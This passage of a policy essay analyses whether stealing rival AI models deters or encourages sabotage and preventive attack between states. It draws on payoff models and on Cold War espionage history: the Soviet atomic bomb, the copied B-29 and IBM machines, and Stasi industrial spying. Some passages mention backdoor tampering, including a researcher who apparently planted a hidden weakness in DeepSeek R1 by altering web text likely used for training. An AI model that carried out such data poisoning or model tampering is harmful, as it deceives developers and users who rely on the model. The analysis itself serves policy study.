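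Hendrycks and Khoja come close to agreeing with their critics about countries with weak AI programmes. They write that Russia, for example, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' development or stealing their best models. If so, the hope of theft helps keep Russia from war. This concedes an important part of the calming argument, though perhaps not the part about sabotage, because they mention theft and disruption together as alternatives to war, and a state might well pursue both.

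### What an attack would buy

The laggard must also consider how much danger an attack would remove. The simple model assumes that successful sabotage removes all of it, but a quantitative model of physical strikes on AI compute suggests that they would delay the target country's superintelligence by roughly one to five years. The model uses a forecast of each country's chips and an estimate of how quickly compute leads to better algorithms to compare when the country would reach superintelligence with and without the strikes. It counts only damage to compute and the chip supply, and assumes that the victim keeps racing and sticks to its construction plans.

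On these assumptions, destroying between 50 and 90 per cent of a country's existing compute causes little delay, because each year's new chips add more compute than the previous year's. Attacks on chip production cause much longer delays if they come early, when the evidence to justify an attack is weakest. In the last year before superintelligence, no attack in the model caused a delay of more than three years. If the victim's government gave most of the surviving chips to its leading lab, it could undo nearly all the delay from a combined attack on data centres and chip production.

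The results depend heavily on the assumption that algorithms will improve very quickly as AI takes over more of the research. If software improved more slowly, lost chips would be harder to make up for. Private investors might also refuse to pay for new data centres that could be bombed, which would lengthen the delay unless the government paid instead.

MIRI also expects sabotage to delay AI development without stopping it. In its experience of tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotage each other's projects in secret, and both projects continue more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without preventing superintelligence altogether. They hope it would delay a destabilising project for some years while states worked out a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

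To include partial success in the simple model, let d be the share of the remaining danger that a successful attack removes. The laggard that feared an escape gained 24 from an attack that removed all the danger, so it now gains 24d. Retaliation lowers its payoff by 20, so it attacks only if d is above about 0.83. Covert interference would probably bring milder retaliation, but it would probably also cause a shorter delay.

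A two-year delay might seem enough to a laggard that was six months behind and expected to take the lead. But it would have to expect its own data centres to survive the leader's response, and its sabotage would have stopped the research it was hoping to steal. For a laggard that mainly feared losing control of AI, the value of the delay would depend on whether the two states used it to agree on limits. The model of strikes assumes that the victim would spend the delay racing.

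## The argument that theft makes sabotage more likely

A laggard that can steal a rival's AI can often sabotage it too. An employee who can copy a model's weights can probably also alter them, and an intruder who has learned how a lab works knows which losses would set it back most. Even a government that gained this access only to spy could then use it to disrupt the lab.

A thief may benefit from the ability to sabotage a rival's AI without using it. Delaney thinks China might plant malicious code in American training runs, or claim to have done so. Either could stop the United States from trusting its own models with sensitive military work, and a decisive strategic advantage would depend on that work. A false claim would be more believable from a country that had already stolen from American labs.

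A stolen model might also help the thief sabotage its rival. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable work done on a computer, and he expects this to make cyber warfare much easier. Since Chinese models have trailed American ones on hacking tests, China might attack American labs more effectively with a stolen model than with its own.

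### Theft on the escalation ladder

The MAIM thesis describes an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and continues through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to possible strikes on data centres. Stealing weights is a form of espionage, so it is one rung below covert sabotage.

The commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's article who called theft arguably a maiming attack also wants rival AI projects to stay vulnerable to each other. The commenter says that hardened data centres and labs whose weights are harder to steal would threaten this. On this view, a leader's exposure to theft helps keep it in check.

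However, theft does not interrupt the leader's model or its research, so the leader has much less reason to retaliate than it would after sabotage. Counting theft as sabotage would also settle by definition whether theft reduces sabotage.

The ladder is more useful for asking whether a state on the bottom rung is likely to climb. Delaney expects China to start with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before anything worse. He notes that cyberattacks between rivals, unlike open strikes, are already normal. A state already inside a lab's network is therefore close to covert interference but far from launching missiles. If theft does encourage sabotage, it probably encourages mostly the covert kind.

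### Stealing first and attacking afterwards

An attack could cost the laggard its supply of stolen research, but this matters less once it has the model it wanted. If it then disabled the original, it might hold the best working model in the world. Let G be the value of that lead to the laggard. The theft has already succeeded, so s in the simple model of the laggard's choice is 1, and the laggard attacks if

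q[(1 − a)L + G] > C

Take L = 100, q = 0.5 and C = 20 as before, and suppose the copy removes nine-tenths of the danger, so a = 0.9. If there is no lead to win, the laggard gains 0.5 × 10 = 5 from attacking, which is less than C, so it waits. If the lead is worth 50, the laggard gains 0.5 × 60 = 30, which is more than C, so it attacks.

However, the same laggard would have gained 50 from attacking if it had stolen nothing. So in this example the copy still makes an attack less attractive, though not by enough to prevent one. The copy makes an attack more attractive only if the laggard values the lead (G) more than it had feared the danger that the copy removed (aL, which is 90 here).

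A laggard's access to a rival's lab can matter more than the technology it steals. As an invented example, suppose that a laggard with no spies in the lab has a 0.5 chance of a successful attack and would lose 60 through retaliation. Spies inside the lab would raise the chance of success to 0.9 and, because the victim might not know whom to blame, cut the expected loss from retaliation to 40.

| Laggard's position | q | Danger left | G | Gain from attacking | C | Choice |
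|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spies in the lab | 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 60 | Wait |
| Spies in the lab, nothing copied | 0.9 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 40 | Attack |
| Model copied, no lead to win | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 40 | Wait |
| Model copied, lead worth 50 | 0.9 | 10 | 50 | 54 | 40 | Attack |

Spies make an attack easier and safer, which makes the laggard more likely to attack. But copying the model removes most of the reason to attack, unless the laggard also wants the lead for itself. A laggard would be especially dangerous if its spies could reach the lab's systems but not its best model, or if it had the model but could not make much use of it.

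For China, G is probably small at present. If the United States has about nine times as much compute, Parrack's rough ratio, China would have to destroy about 89 per cent of it just to draw level. American companies would also still have their weights, because they can keep copies in many places, and could run them again as soon as they had the chips. An attack that made the United States distrust its own models might produce a longer lead with less effort.

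Retaliation is also likely to be harsher when the attacker is trying to get ahead. Delaney expects that if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate in response. If that escalation raised C from 20 to 35 in the first example, the laggard for whom a lead is worth 50 would wait.

If an attack would also cost it F, the value of future thefts, the laggard attacks only if

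q[(1 − a)L + G − F] > C

With C back at 20, a lead worth 50 then justifies an attack only if F is below 20. F is likely to be large while each new model soon makes the last one obsolete. It would shrink if the laggard believed the model it had just stolen could continue the research by itself. The laggard would therefore be most tempted to steal first and attack afterwards once models could do most AI research, which is also when a leader would guard them most closely.

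### How the leader might react

A leader that expects a rival to steal its technology also expects to lose its monopoly, and may use force to preserve it. Burdette and Demelash judged such a war unlikely, but more likely than a war to prevent a monopoly. They based this on a framework of the variables that make preventive war more or less likely, an analysis of how AGI would affect those variables, and three scenarios in which war might break out. Their judgement therefore doesn't include a measured rate of attack.

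Other writers disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest put the MAIM thesis at the high end of the range and an article by Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion but refers to preventive attacks where the earlier paper had preventive war. This brings the finding closer to sabotage, since a limited strike on a data centre would be an attack without necessarily being a war. The passages that Clark quotes name four variables:

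- the characteristics of the expected shift in power
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable

Clark takes the paper to mean that a state in the lead is more likely to attack. The sentence he is explaining does not specify which side would attack, but his reading fits the paper's conclusion about monopolies.

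The more likely the leader thinks theft is, the larger the shift in power it expects. In the earlier example based on Bas and Coe's model, the leader would win a war 90 per cent of the time if it alone had the technology and half the time if both sides had it. Suppose the leader already has the technology and puts the chance of theft in the next period at 20 per cent. It then expects its chance of winning to fall by 8 percentage points, compared with 32 points if it puts the chance of theft at 80 per cent. Repeated theft may also convince the leader that its rival is hostile and that a conflict will come sooner or later.

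The leader has better reasons for restraint, since an attack may be ineffective and dangerous. It cannot recover a stolen model by force, because the thief can copy the file. It would have to attack the data centres where the laggard runs the model, and the laggard may have nuclear weapons. The leader also still has its own model and usually more chips, so it is hardly defenceless. Its motive to attack would be strongest before the theft, or while the laggard was still struggling to use the stolen model, because after that it would have no monopoly left to defend.

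The RAND version recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. This would make sabotage less effective without making the weights much harder to steal. Dispersal might also help a thief, since there could be more sites to guard. A laggard would then have more reason to steal and less reason to attack.

### Whether the leader's promises would hold

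The laggard also has to judge what the leader would do with its advantage, and expected theft can make the leader's promises less credible. Patell and Guest model a leader that promises not to use a decisive advantage against its rival and suffers a penalty m if it breaks the promise. An aggressive leader, which would gain V from dominating the rival, keeps the promise only if m is at least V.

Patell and Guest then add the possibility that an unused advantage may not last, because the rival might develop powerful AI of its own. If an aggressive leader expects to lose r in this way, it keeps its promise only if the penalty m is greater than V + r. With V = 50 and r = 30, the penalty would have to exceed 80 instead of 50. Patell and Guest are discussing the rival's own development, but theft would get the rival to powerful AI sooner. A leader that expected theft would have more reason to use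 its advantage while it lasted, and a laggard that foresaw this would have more reason to attack early.

The same model contains an offsetting effect. If an aggressive leader fears losing its advantage more than it fears a war now, it may refuse to make a promise with a large penalty attached. A leader that did make such a promise would then show that it was restrained, so the laggard could safely wait.

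Discovering a large theft might also make the leader more aggressive, for instance by bringing more hostile officials to power. In another version of the model, a restrained leader turns aggressive with probability p before it gains its advantage. The laggard attacks if p is greater than the cost of war divided by its loss from being dominated. With a cost of 20 and a loss of 100, that threshold is 20 per cent, so the laggard would attack if the discovery raised p from 15 to 25 per cent. But if the stolen AI model also cut its loss from 100 to 60, the threshold would rise to 33 per cent and the laggard would still wait.

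So far, the American response to known thefts has been mild. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) describes two cases that ended in criminal trials. In 2021, a federal jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who had spent about five years trying to steal aviation secrets, including engine designs. In January 2026, another jury convicted Linwei Ding, who had taken thousands of pages of AI trade secrets from Google. Governments generally expect their rivals to spy on them and respond with prosecutions, expulsions and better security.

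That tolerance may not extend to the theft of a model that the leader expects to decide the balance of power. Delaney notes that accepted strategic thinking can change quickly, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. Brundage warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. A leader that believed this about a laggard with a stolen model might treat the theft as the start of an attack.

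### Claims that China is already doing both

In a paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, Mahmood argues that theft and sabotage are parts of a single Chinese campaign. If he were right, it would be hard to argue that theft is keeping China from sabotage. But his evidence for theft and his evidence for sabotage differ greatly in strength.

The evidence of copying is substantial. Besides the Ding conviction, Mahmood cites Anthropic's report that Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its models. He also cites OpenAI's report that a Chinese hacking group had been trying to get into the company since at least 2024. The evidence that China has stolen the weights of leading models is weaker, because it is mostly what employees of American labs told interviewers they believed.

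Mahmood documents no case of Chinese sabotage of an American AI lab. He writes that China "may soon" exploit the weaknesses of AI systems to slow American development, and that it could "eventually" turn to more direct methods, such as taking data centres offline. He says such attacks would be a substantial escalation, which implies that they have not yet happened. The only existing measure he describes as slowing America down is that China made DeepSeek researchers hand in their passports. That may keep talent from American companies, but it does not disrupt their work.

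His best example of tampering happened to a Chinese company. In 2025 a Western researcher planted a hidden weakness in DeepSeek's R1 model by changing text on the open internet that the company was likely to train on. The researcher needed no spy inside DeepSeek, so the case shows that sabotage can take little effort, but not that theft enables it. Hidden weaknesses are very hard to detect, so the lack of a known case of Chinese tampering is only modest evidence that none exists.

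The best evidence that China seeks access for disruption comes from outside AI. In a February 2024 advisory, which Patell and Guest cite, American security agencies reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had broken into critical infrastructure in the United States and kept their access. The agencies judged that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt it in a crisis. China could prepare in the same way inside AI labs, and from the outside this would look much like ordinary spying.

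Mahmood thinks that nationalising China's AI industry would make both theft and sabotage more effective. Researchers could tell the intelligence services which methods they needed, and state hackers could work with the same researchers on ways to corrupt American models. Nationalisation would also leave the choice between theft and sabotage to the government alone, which would know how much its developers relied on American research and what they would lose if an attack cut off their access to it.

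## How much time espionage saved the Soviet Union and East Germany

A government considering an attack on the rival it steals from needs to estimate what the thefts are worth. The Cold War offers the best evidence, because the Soviet Union and East Germany stole Western technology for decades and researchers have since read some of their files. This evidence gives rough values for two quantities in the simple model of the laggard's choice: s, the chance that theft works in time, and a, the share of the danger that it removes.

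### What the spies gave the Soviet bomb project

In the autumn of 1941, Soviet intelligence obtained the Maud Report, a British study of the atomic bomb, from the spy John Cairncross at almost the same time as the Americans received it (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*, 2011). The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall later passed on richer material from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. Spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical documents in all, according to *Nuclear espionage and AI governance*. The historian Michael Gordin, in a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council, counted about 1,000 pages as very pertinent.

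The most valuable secret was implosion, in which explosives arranged around a ball of plutonium crush it inwards to set off the bomb. The simplest atomic bomb fires one lump of uranium into another down a tube, but it needs almost pure uranium-235, a rare form that is extremely hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium is easier to get because reactors can make it from ordinary uranium, but in a tube its chain reaction starts too early and the bomb fizzles. Fuchs and Hall each reported the implosion design, and having two sources reassured Moscow that it was not American disinformation.

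Implosion mattered even more because the Soviet Union was short of good uranium. By late in the war General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had gained control of 97 per cent of the world's known deposits. The Soviet Union's poor ore was good enough for making plutonium, but separating enough uranium-235 from it would have been slower and more expensive. Stealing the idea of implosion therefore helped the Soviet Union get around an American blockade on materials.

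Spies also sent methods for separating uranium, plans of the separation plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and data on a Canadian reactor. One spy, Alan Nunn May, handed over 162 micrograms of uranium-235. But Gordin says that none of the documents included a scale, so Soviet engineers did not know how big the factories had to be. Fuchs and Hall had explained the basic idea of implosion, but Soviet physicists had to work out the rest.

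Much of what the Soviet bomb project needed was public. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official history of its own bomb project. Groves allowed it to contain only what a well-equipped laboratory could have found out for itself within one to two years. The Soviet authorities translated the report and distributed it widely, and thousands of engineers and workers used it to learn the order of the processes and the kinds of plant required. Readers could also guess from its omissions which methods were probably dead ends. Only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies could read the spies' documents, and many Soviet physicists were shocked to learn in the late 1980s how much their country had stolen.

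Moscow was slow to use its spies' reports on the atomic bomb. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste resources. The full-scale programme began only after Hiroshima, four years after the first reports, according to *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly article about David Holloway's history of the same name. Stalin then told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, "Ask for whatever you like." In 1950 the CIA estimated that as many as 460,000 people were working on the bomb.

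The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test. If Beria had trusted his spies in 1941, the gap would presumably have been shorter. His doubts also matter for the argument that expecting to steal a rival's technology reassures a country that is behind, because a government that thinks its stolen documents may be fakes cannot take much comfort from them.

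### How many years the spies saved

Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which would mean the spies saved two or three years. He points out that the country already had strong schools of physics and radiochemistry, and that its scientists had made much progress in working out the conditions for a chain reaction before Germany invaded in 1941. He thinks they could use the stolen material well only because they were already so advanced. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 1994 that, by some estimates, the spies had saved about two years.

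American forecasts from the 1940s give a rough check on Holloway's dates, because the forecasters did not know how much had leaked. In 1946 some of them expected a Soviet bomb around 1951, and in 1948 the physicist Arthur Compton said it would take until at least 1952, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* These forecasts agree well with his, but others were much further off. Groves eventually settled on 20 years, partly because he was counting on his control of uranium.

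Gordin doubts the spies saved any time. Beria had every piece of stolen information checked two or three times and set up parallel laboratories to do it, while a separate team of German scientists worked on the bomb as a backup. The stolen material also had to be translated from English. Gordin considers it an open question whether the documents were worth this effort, and thinks the Soviet Union would probably have got the bomb "in not much longer" from public information.

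*Nuclear espionage and AI governance* answers that checking a design should normally be easier than inventing one. This seems right, particularly since Soviet physicists would have had to do many of the same experiments to test their own design. Kurchatov wrote to a senior official that intelligence had let the project skip many laborious stages of research.

The people involved had reputations to protect, which makes their accounts hard to weigh. Yuli Khariton, the Soviet bomb's chief designer, and Yuri Smirnov wrote *The Khariton version* to refute the claim that spies rather than physicists were responsible for the bomb. At the other extreme, a book review published by the CIA calls the 1949 test "the direct result" of Soviet infiltration. Mark Kramer, who directs Cold War studies at Harvard, takes a middle position. According to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in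 US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019), he thinks espionage helped the scientists more than they would admit, by steering them away from false leads. Barton Bernstein, writing with Schweber and colleagues, warns that much of the Soviet project apparently remains secret.

Two years is a fair central estimate of the time saved. The maximum is probably three, and Gordin's estimate is zero. By Holloway's dates, the American monopoly would have lasted six or seven years without the spies instead of four, so espionage shortened it by 33 to 43 per cent. If the danger to the Soviet Union was proportional to the length of the monopoly, *a* was between about 0.3 and 0.4.

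Gordin concedes that the spies "surely saved much uncertainty", and reducing uncertainty can be valuable even if the project finishes no earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lagging country working alone has an 80 per cent chance of finishing in five years and a 20 per cent chance of choosing a bad method and needing twelve. Its average wait is 6.4 years. If stolen documents rule out the bad method and do nothing else, the average falls to five. A historian who compared the actual date with the most likely alternative would conclude that the spies had saved no time, but the country's government would have been right to feel safer because the documents had removed the risk of a seven-year delay.

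The Soviet bomb helped make Stalin less cautious. In 1948 he refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South for fear that the United States would intervene, but in 1950 he approved one, partly because he expected the bomb to deter the Americans. Holloway does not think the test ended Stalin's sense of insecurity. Copying the American weapon had ended the US monopoly but left the Soviet Union well behind in numbers. It had used its only bomb in the test, while the United States had owned 56 a year earlier. The test also gave American advocates of a hydrogen bomb a powerful argument, and President Truman ordered a crash programme in January 1950.

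### A copied bomber and a copied computer

Soviet engineers sometimes had a full-size original to copy. In 1944 several American B-29 bombers, damaged or short of fuel after raids on Japanese targets, came down in the Soviet Far East. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft. In 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29, the most advanced bomber in the world, instead of developing Tupolev's own design. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart and had factories across the country reproduce its parts, with many adjustments because Soviet mills rolled metal in metric thicknesses.

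The copy, the Tu-4, flew in May 1947, about two years after Stalin's order. Boeing had also taken about two years to get from its prototype order to the B-29's first flight in September 1942, so copying a complete aircraft was no faster than designing the original. But it gave the Soviet Union a modern heavy bomber, which its industry had never built before.

The Tu-4 entered service in 1949, five years after the B-29 first saw combat. By then the Americans had a larger bomber, the B-36, in service and a jet, the B-47, in testing. The Tu-4 could reach most American cities only on a one-way flight. In Korea in 1951, Soviet-built jet fighters shot down so many B-29s that the Americans stopped sending them out by day, which showed that the Tu-4 was vulnerable too. The copy was therefore of limited use in closing the gap in bombers. But Soviet factories learned new materials and methods by building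 it, and Tupolev's team built on it to design the Tu-95, a long-range bomber of the 1950s that Russia still flies.

In 1965 IBM began delivering its System/360, a family of large and small computers that could all run the same programs. Soviet computers at the time came in many incompatible types and had little software. At the end of the 1960s the Soviet government decided to work with its East European allies to build a family of machines compatible with IBM's, so that users could run IBM's programs. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the fastest Soviet computer of the day, opposed the plan.

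The first of these machines appeared in about 1972, seven years after IBM's. By then IBM was selling the next generation, System/370, and the Soviet bloc's version of that followed in the late 1970s, again about seven years late. Some historians think the decision to copy IBM kept the Soviet Union behind the United States, because each Soviet generation had to wait for an American one and the programme took engineers and money away from original designs.

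It is hard to tell how much of the lag copying caused. Soviet computing was already behind in the 1960s, and Soviet factories would have struggled to make good chips and disk drives for any design. Copying also gave users the software they lacked. Still, Soviet physicists kept their own research going when they copied an atomic bomb, and in Holloway's account they then developed the hydrogen bomb independently. The computer industry, by contrast, went on copying from one generation of machines to the next.

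### What East Germany got from its industrial spies

Single cases cannot show what would have happened without the spies, and historians' estimates of the time saved in the atomic case still differ by up to three years. The best statistical evidence comes from the files of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses those files to estimate how much stolen information helped East German industry between 1970 and 1989.

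The Stasi kept a database of the scientific and technical information that its informants sent from the West, recording the date, source and keywords for each item. The database, which survived the end of East Germany by luck, lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants. Half of the informants sent four items or fewer. The most prolific informant, codenamed Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and sent 5,344. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match 151,627 of the items to 16 industrial sectors. About two-thirds of the matched items concerned computers and electronics.

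They then compared each sector's productivity in East and West Germany. Their measure was total factor productivity, the output that an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. An earlier version, which Glitz and Meyersson (2017) circulated under the same title, sets out the method in detail. In simplified form, the equation for each sector is

change in ln(A_W/A_E) = ρ(S/Y) + η(patent gap) − θ ln(A_W/A_E) + sector effect + year effect

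A_W and A_E are productivity in West and East Germany, and the change in the gap between them is measured over the next three years. S is the number of stolen items received in the previous three years, and Y is the East German sector's output in millions of euros. The patent gap is a proxy for the difference in the two countries' own research. The sector and year effects control for anything that made an industry unusual in every period or a period unusual in every industry. If theft helped East Germany, ρ should be negative, and the working paper's estimate is −0.049. A one-standard-deviation increase, 1.4 items per million euros of output, therefore narrowed the productivity gap by about 7 per cent over three years.

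Glitz and Meyersson tested whether their result could be explained by the Stasi placing its spies where it already expected East Germany to catch up. They counted only the information they would expect from informants already in place in 1970, and separately looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects. They also found no sign that the stolen information narrowed the gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which had no access to it.

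Their published estimate is that, without the spying, East German productivity as a proportion of West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower by the end of the Cold War. *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, expresses the same result as productivity about 15 per cent higher with the spying, and puts the benefit at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The 2017 version of the study put the loss without spying at only about 6 per cent, so the size of the effect is sensitive to the method of calculation.

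The working paper puts East German industrial productivity in 1989 at 35 per cent of the West German level. The published estimate implies that it would have been about 30 per cent without spying, so two decades of large-scale theft had closed only about 5 points of a 70-point gap.

Electronics, the Stasi's main target, is the most relevant sector for AI because its technology was advancing so quickly. West German electronics was 4.8 times as productive as East German electronics in 1972 and 5.2 times as productive in 1989, so East Germany fell further behind despite receiving some 100,000 items of intelligence on electronics. The working paper estimates that the ratio would have reached 6.6 without them. By that estimate, espionage prevented about three-quarters of the widening but did not narrow the original gap.

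The Stasi graded the items it received from 1980 onwards, and the 2.8 per cent of graded items that it rated "very valuable" had by far the largest effect per item. Items with low ratings also seemed to help, which may mean that the Stasi's graders were poor judges of value. Theft worked best where East Germany was already close to the West. The estimated effect per item was about 12 times as large in the quarter of cases where the gap was smallest as in the group where it was largest, and in the latter group the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

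The spying harmed East Germany's own research. Where more stolen information arrived, East German enterprises applied for fewer patents over the next three years, while West German patenting did not change. An increase of 1.4 items of information per million euros of output was associated with a fall in patenting equal to about half the East German average, although the estimate is imprecise. The estimates of how spying affected productivity already account for this loss.

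Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" and "not a strategy to become a world leader" in a *Science* article reposted by the website OODA Loop. The historian Kristie Macrakis, who had spent more than a decade working on the Stasi's databases, told *Science* that the two economists had put numbers on what she had already found, according to Georgia Tech, her university. Macrakis and the economists agree that theft displaced research. She argued that East German industrial espionage was ultimately a failure, while the 2017 paper calls it a success, but she was judging East Germany against its ambition to lead the world in computers.

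East Germany's spying cost a tiny fraction of its estimated benefit. The last head of the country's foreign intelligence service put the service's yearly operating budget in the late 1980s at about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. With returns like these, a laggard would have a large F, the value of the future thefts that an attack would put at risk, even if theft never let it catch up with its rival.

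A gap can also narrow because theft weakens the victim. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) examines 164 publicly disclosed cases of spying on American companies between 1995 and 2024, about 80 per cent of which benefited China. Revenue and research spending at the targeted companies fell by about 40 per cent within five years. There was no such fall at companies where the spying failed, which suggests that the thefts caused it. However, the study found no evidence that Chinese exporters gained market share in the same industries.

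The Stasi's thefts did not slow West German productivity growth, probably because East and West German firms hardly competed for customers. Chinese and American AI companies do compete, so theft could cost the leader money as well as help the laggard. However, the American losses were concentrated in industries that spent relatively little on research, where a company may depend on one established technology for years. AI laboratories spend heavily on research and replace their models within months, so theft would probably hurt them less.

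### From these cases to AI

None of these thefts closed a gap within months. The table gives the date when each side first had a working version.

| Technology | Leader | Copier | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium bomb (first test) | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| B-29 and Tu-4 (first flight) | September 1942 | May 1947 | Nearly 5 years |
| System/360 and the Soviet-bloc copy | 1965 | About 1972 | About 7 years |

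The shortest of these lags is about eight times China's current lag in AI. Each includes years before the copier had the design or decided to use it, so the lags overstate how long the copying itself took.

In these cases s was high if it counts every delivery by the spies, but lower if it counts only those that came in time. In November 1986 the East German optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, hoping to have them in 1987. The important deliveries arrived between May and September 1988, 18 to 22 months after the request. Known cases also tend to be successful ones, so they probably make s look higher than it was.

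For the atomic bomb, a was between 0.3 and 0.4, if the length of the monopoly is the right measure. For East German industry as a whole, it was less than 0.1, if the productivity gap is the right measure. Even with s equal to 1, these values would be too low to restrain the laggard in the simple model's example, where s times a had to exceed 0.6. But a gap in factory productivity is not the same as what a government fears, and both states got much more from the few items that mattered most.

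a is probably higher for AI. Soviet spies stole a design, but the country still needed reactors, a plutonium works and hundreds of thousands of workers to make one bomb from it. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. The thief can also test the model at once, whereas Kurchatov could be sure of his bomb only by exploding it. This would remove most of the checking that Gordin thinks may have cancelled out the time saved, though the thief would still need to search for hidden tampering. Stolen training methods would still take expensive experiments to verify. China is also close to the frontier, and the Stasi's information was most useful in sectors close to the frontier.

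The pace of AI supports the opposite conclusion. A 1945 bomb design still made a terrible weapon in 1949, but a four-year-old AI model is of little use to a state trying to keep up. In this respect AI is more like electronics, where a constant supply of stolen material kept East Germany from falling much further behind but never let it catch up. That might be enough for China if it were content to stay six months behind, as long as the supply continued and research did not speed up.

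China's shortage of chips is more like the Soviet shortage of good uranium ore. The stolen implosion design was so valuable because it let the Soviet Union use the poor ore it had. The equivalent for China would be an American method for getting much more out of each chip, which might be more useful to China than the weights of a finished model. But the method would not do much to close the gap with the United States, since the Americans would be using it too.

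Heavy reliance on theft might also give China more to lose from an attack that cut off the supply of stolen material. If that material displaced research in Chinese laboratories, as it did in East Germany, those laboratories would be less able to manage without it. China would also have more to lose if the United States guarded its laboratories properly. Chinese AI companies still do a good deal of original research, so they probably don't depend on theft that heavily yet.

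## Why stolen designs often failed to give the thief the skill

The information the Stasi stole most helped the East German industries that were already close to the West German level. Engineers who can nearly do something themselves can fill the gaps in a rival's documents, and the gaps are often large.

Much of what the documents lack is tacit knowledge. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who moved from Germany to Britain in 1933 and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a CIA journal article on weapons of mass destruction, that Polanyi's motive was partly political. Polanyi feared that governments would take control of science, and argued that they could never possess knowledge that only a practising researcher has.

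In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser from North America. None of them got it to work from written instructions alone. The ones that succeeded had sent someone to a laboratory with a working laser, received a visitor from one, or talked at length with people who had built one. Even the builders did not know exactly which of the things they did mattered, so they could not have written complete instructions.

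Cyclotrons, early machines for smashing atoms, spread in much the same way in the 1930s. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers about them, but Dennis writes that other laboratories often could not build one without hiring one of Lawrence's students.

The copiers in these cases could freely read what the inventors had published and ask them questions, but they still needed people who already had the skill. Copying is probably harder for a thief, who usually has nobody to ask.

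Some tacit knowledge is eventually built into equipment that a laboratory can buy. When biologists first used PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands". Now laboratories buy a machine and learn to run it.

### What bomb designers could not write down

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied Polanyi's idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article that MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*. Many of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb had expected the design to be easy once they had enough uranium or plutonium. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the extra work was engineering, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and setting them off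 at almost exactly the same instant.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, most of them American. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they did not fully trust them. They thought a prediction pretty good if the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. They used what they called judgement to decide which parts of a program to believe. They said a newcomer with the right physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job properly. Estimates of the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from 50 to 70. One designer had tried to put what designers knew into a secret textbook but couldn't.

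Factory workers had skills of their own. In one process for bonding metals, the human eye was better than any instrument at spotting the slight change in shine that meant a surface was clean.

The designers had a reason to exaggerate the importance of judgement, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests and it helped their case to say that only testing could teach it. But MacKenzie and Spinardi found that colleagues who supported a ban did not deny that judgement was important, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had the most reason to defend the programs. A better objection is that most of these people had worked on compact, advanced warheads, in which a small error can cause a failure, while a heavy, simple bomb tolerates larger errors.

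If the skill of designing nuclear weapons is in people, a country can lose it when they leave or die. The United States stopped nuclear testing for three years from 1958, and some senior staff left. The designers who remained grew more confident in their calculations, until a later test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected their warheads. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that if nobody designed or built nuclear weapons for about two generations, a country that had kept every drawing would still have to partly reinvent the bomb. A thief who has the drawings is in a similar position.

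### Two attempts to copy the same bomb

The Soviet Union and Britain both tried to copy the plutonium bomb that the Americans tested in July 1945. The Soviet team had Klaus Fuchs's detailed description of it but nobody who had worked at Los Alamos. When Khariton, the chief designer, asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. The engineering seems to have caused the most trouble, and in 1948 the project had to bring in an experienced mechanical engineer to run it.

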